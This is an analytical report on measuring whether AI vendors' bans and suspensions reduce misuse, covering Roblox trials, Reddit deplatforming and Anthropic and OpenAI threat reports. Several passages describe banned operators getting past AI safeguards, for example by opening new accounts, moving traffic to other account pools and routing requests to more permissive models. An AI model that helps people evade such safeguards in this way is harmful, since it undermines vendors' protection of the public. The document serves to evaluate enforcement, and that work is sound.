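Of these changes, only better detection is clearly an improvement. Anthropic's totals don't show which one caused the jump in its bans in the first half of 2026. A fall in bans is just as ambiguous, because misusers may have given up or the detector may have stopped working.

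Repeat registrations distort the count most when one organisation controls thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's reasoning and train its own models on it. When Anthropic banned those accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. The bans added thousands to Anthropic's total of banned accounts but barely interrupted Alibaba's activity.

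### Five better measures

The vendor should fix the definition of each measure in advance. Otherwise it could improve its figures by changing what it counts.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to loss of access | Days from an account's first violation to the vendor cutting it off | It leaves out misusers the vendor never catches |
| Return rate | Share of barred people who regain access through any account within 90 days | It misses returns that the vendor does not recognise |
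| Repeat violations | Share of suspended users who break the rules again within 90 days of regaining access | Users who switch accounts look reformed |
| Harm per active user | Violations in a random sample of all use, weighted by severity and scaled up to the whole service, divided by the number of active users | It falls when many harmless users join |
| Wrongful-ban rate | Share of a random sample of bans that independent reviewers find unjustified | Reviewers may lack evidence that the vendor has deleted |

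The measured time between the start of misuse and the loss of access depends on how long the vendor keeps records. If it deletes conversations after 30 days, misuse that began three months ago may seem to have begun last month. The vendor should also count the harmful answers its model gave before access was withdrawn, because a week of misuse could involve three requests or 30,000.

A vendor can estimate how many returning users it misses by banning some of its own testers and asking them to get back in. Suppose it recognises 40% of the testers who return, and detects 6% of real barred users coming back. If real users are as easy to recognise as the testers, the true return rate is about 15%. Practised evaders are probably harder to recognise, so the rate could be higher.

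The vendor has to estimate harm per active user from a sample of all use, because the number of flagged conversations changes whenever it adjusts its detector. But a simple random sample will usually miss very rare misuse. If one conversation in a million helps with a serious attack, a sample of 10,000 has only a 1% chance of including one. The vendor can sample suspicious conversations more heavily and then correct for the oversampling. It should also publish total harm, since harm per user can fall while the total rises.

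Reviewers checking for wrongful bans need to see the whole account. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) sampled tweets and found that some users had lost their accounts even though their sampled tweet was inoffensive. Scams made up 23.2% of these users' other tweets, compared with 0.2% for similar users who had kept their accounts. A reviewer who read only the sampled tweet would have thought many of these suspensions were mistakes.

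A fairly small audit can estimate how often bans are unjustified. If reviewers find 50 unjustified bans in a random sample of 1,000, the estimated rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 6.5%. The reviewers should also judge some accounts that the vendor did not ban, without knowing which accounts were banned, so that the vendor's decisions do not influence theirs.

### Suspension length on Roblox

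The strongest evidence on the length of suspensions comes from Roblox, an online gaming platform. *In Suspense About Suspensions?* (Gleason, Leavitt and Daly, 2025) reports two randomised trials that ran there for 26 days in summer 2024. The first gave 511,304 users either a one-hour or a one-day suspension for their first violation in a month. The second gave 262,745 users either a one-day or a three-day suspension for their second violation. All three researchers worked for Roblox.

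| | One day instead of one hour | Three days instead of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended after the shorter suspension | 27% | 47% |
| Relative change in that share with the longer one | −6.7% | −8.1% |
| Change in the number of further penalties | −6.4% | −3.4% |
| Change in total time spent on Roblox | Not significant | Not significant |

The longer suspensions prevented about two users in every 100 from reoffending in the first trial and about four in the second. They worked better on first-time offenders. In the first trial, reoffending fell by 12.6% among users with no earlier violations on record but by only 4.4% among those with five or more.

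Many users probably got around the suspensions. Gleason and colleagues grouped accounts that seemed to belong to one person, so they could see violations on a user's other accounts. While only the longer suspension was still in force, it reduced reoffending by 33% in the first trial and 26% in the second, whereas a suspension that nobody could evade would have reduced it by 100%.

Three weeks after the suspensions began, reoffending was still 3.1% lower with the longer suspension in the first trial and 4.6% lower in the second, which Gleason and colleagues interpret as a lasting effect. The rates count violations from the start of the suspension, so the differences include violations that the longer suspension prevented simply by keeping people out. The trials show that longer suspensions reduced violations over the whole period, but they are weaker evidence that people behaved better once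 they were back.

*Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) compared Wikipedia editors blocked for a day or less with those blocked for longer and found no significant difference in how often they reoffended. However, 30% of those with long blocks quit within a month, compared with 24% of those with short ones. The blocks were not assigned at random, so if administrators gave longer blocks to worse offenders, that could have hidden a real deterrent effect.

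A drop in activity does not necessarily mean better conduct. *I'll be back* (2021) found that restored Twitter accounts posted significantly less than they had before their suspension, but people may post less and still break the rules just as often per post.

### Banned communities and where they went

Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion communities, has repeatedly closed whole communities. After it banned FatPeopleHate and CoonTown in 2015, many of their members stopped using their accounts, and those who stayed reduced their use of hate speech by 80%, according to research that Gleason and colleagues cite. Members tried to set up replacement communities on Reddit but failed, according to *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). In 2020, Reddit removed about 2,000 communities, and 15.6% of their participants left the site, according to *The Great Ban*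 (2024). *Reddit Rehab* (2025) notes that, more often, few people leave entirely and most carry on in other communities.

Some of those who left Reddit went to Voat, a smaller rival. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) followed migrants from FatPeopleHate and from GreatAwakening, a community devoted to the QAnon conspiracy theory. Both communities ended up smaller and less active. But GreatAwakening's migrants were much more likely to abandon Reddit altogether, and those who did were more active and more toxic on Voat than their counterparts from FatPeopleHate. They also kept talking to many of the same people. The ban on GreatAwakening coincided with Voat's largest day of registrations since 2015, according to *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025).

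Two other communities, The_Donald and Incels, moved to websites of their own. According to the summary in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026), fewer people took part there, but some of the content became more extreme. Whether such a ban reduces total harm depends on the size of both changes. If participation halves and each remaining member does 50% more harm, total harm falls by a quarter, but if each does twice as much, it stays the same.

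Closing an entire service may achieve less. When Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a lightly moderated social network, Parler's users did not reduce their overall use of fringe platforms, according to research cited in *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024). The paper itself found a clearer benefit from removing individual influencers.

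Reddit's milder measure, the quarantine, hides a community from search results and the front page. It greatly reduced recruitment but made little difference to existing members. An AI vendor's limits on a risky feature might similarly discourage casual newcomers more than people who already depend on it.

### What carries over to AI services

AI vendors can also expect people with spare accounts to use them during a suspension, and first-time offenders will probably respond better than habitual ones. But Roblox excluded extremely serious violations from its trials, so the results are a better guide to penalties for spam or careless rule-breaking than for organised crime.

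The drop in activity after migration is less likely to carry over to AI misuse. A banned Reddit community loses readers and potential recruits that a smaller site cannot fully replace, but somebody who uses a model to write malware doesn't need an audience, only another model that will help.

Anthropic reports that staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities but gave up when its safeguards spoiled the results. They then continued the copying with the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because they judged the safeguards on both to be weaker.

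Roblox players also report each other, but nobody else sees a private chat with an AI. Recorded violations may then fall because users have learned to avoid the classifier, as drivers in the IIHS and MIT study learned to satisfy the steering sensor. An assessor should check any improvement against evidence from outside the classifier, such as reports from victims or other companies.

### Three cases from threat reports

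In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more dangerous. The request was linked to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic doesn't say how long the platform had been running. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and informed the authorities.

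The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, it was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new names, while its customers still reached Claude through partners that kept no records. It also changed the software to send biology questions to more permissive models. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit the results. The ban briefly delayed the operator and shifted some of its activity elsewhere, but the investigation gave Anthropic and other companies information they could use against it.

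OpenAI describes a slower return by Stop News, a covert Russian influence operation that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed the operation in October 2024 and reported a year later that it had banned new accounts that were trying to continue it. The operators now made far fewer images with ChatGPT and used it to write video scripts, some apparently for other companies' video generators. By August 2025, their main X account had 172 followers, although 50 videos on a related YouTube channel had about 255,000 views. OpenAI does not say when the new accounts opened, so we can't tell how long the first bans kept the operators away.

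In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. By the time Anthropic banned the consultant, the service had installed the platform on its own machines with a locally run model. Anthropic acknowledges that the ban interrupted further engineering but had no effect on the installed system. Anthropic reports no attempt to return, but this is little evidence that the ban worked, because the customer already had a working product.

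These cases show that a barred operator can return within days and that a ban can come too late, but not how often either happens. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the 832 banned accounts in a separate study of hacking because it had enough detail to analyse them, so they may also overrepresent attackers who were careless or stayed active for a long time.

Returns are also hard to count. OpenAI learned only from Anthropic's published findings that the people behind A2Z, an operation OpenAI had banned, had moved to Claude. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes an X account that posted images an earlier Chinese operation had also used, but does not treat this as enough evidence to connect the two. A cautious vendor will record such a case as new, which lowers its measured return rate.

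Readers need to know what a vendor means by "disrupted" to judge whether misuse fell. In its section on weapons, Anthropic uses the word to mean that it banned every account it could link to the actor. An operation can survive those bans. For example, a weapons-development group in Yemen had already built simulation software that worked without Claude.

### Studies a vendor could run

A vendor can compare users just below and just above the threshold for a penalty. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) did this on Facebook, which automatically deleted comments when a classifier's score was high enough. Users on either side of the threshold had written very similar comments, so later differences between them were probably due to the deletion. In the following week, first-time offenders who lost a comment posted 4.6 fewer comments and needed 0.12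 fewer interventions. Over four weeks, the effect on commenting faded, but the effect on rule-breaking mostly lasted.

Repeat offenders on Facebook also lost the right to post for 24 hours. The researchers excluded that day from the follow-up, because people who could not post would otherwise have appeared to have reformed. A study of AI suspensions should also exclude the suspension period, and report violations during it separately as a measure of evasion.

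An AI vendor can estimate the effect of a third strike by taking users who already have two and comparing those whose next request scored just under the threshold for a third with those whose next request scored just over it. Comparing all users with two strikes to all users with three would be misleading, because those with three have usually broken more rules. The comparison near the threshold works only if users cannot control their scores precisely and nothing else happens at the same threshold. It also measures the effect only on borderline cases, which may differ from the effect on flagrant ones.

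A company can also introduce a new rule in stages, choosing at random which groups of users get it first. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, began filtering offensive comments in five waves between August and October 2022. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) found that every measure of behaviour changed over the study period, whether or not users had the filter. The filter changed only how many offensive comments people saw. In a before-and-after comparison, it could have appeared to cause changes that would have happened anyway. AI vendors are especially at risk of this error because they often release new models and safeguards at the same time as new rules.

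Random assignment shows the effect of suspension length most clearly, but the vendor has to decide which risks it can accept. *Reducing Sexual Predation and Victimization Through Warnings and Awareness among High-Risk Users* (2025) describes a trial on an avatar platform that warned high-risk players in one group and no one in the other. This makes the comparison simple but withholds a possible protection from people who might need it. Roblox's approach is easier to defend because it suspended everyone in the study and excluded the most serious cases.

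An AI vendor could follow Roblox and compare, for example, one-day and three-day suspensions for spam. It should assign people, not accounts, to each group and stop early if one group does much more harm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in Roblox's first trial, the vendor would need roughly 9,000 users in each group. Anthropic bans far more accounts than that every day, though it does not publish how many users it suspends.

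The threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contain no experiment of this kind, and Anthropic's ban totals do not compare one penalty with another. Both companies could start with the threshold method, which uses records of past decisions and changes no one's penalty. They could publish the differences between groups without revealing the threshold or the signals behind the score.
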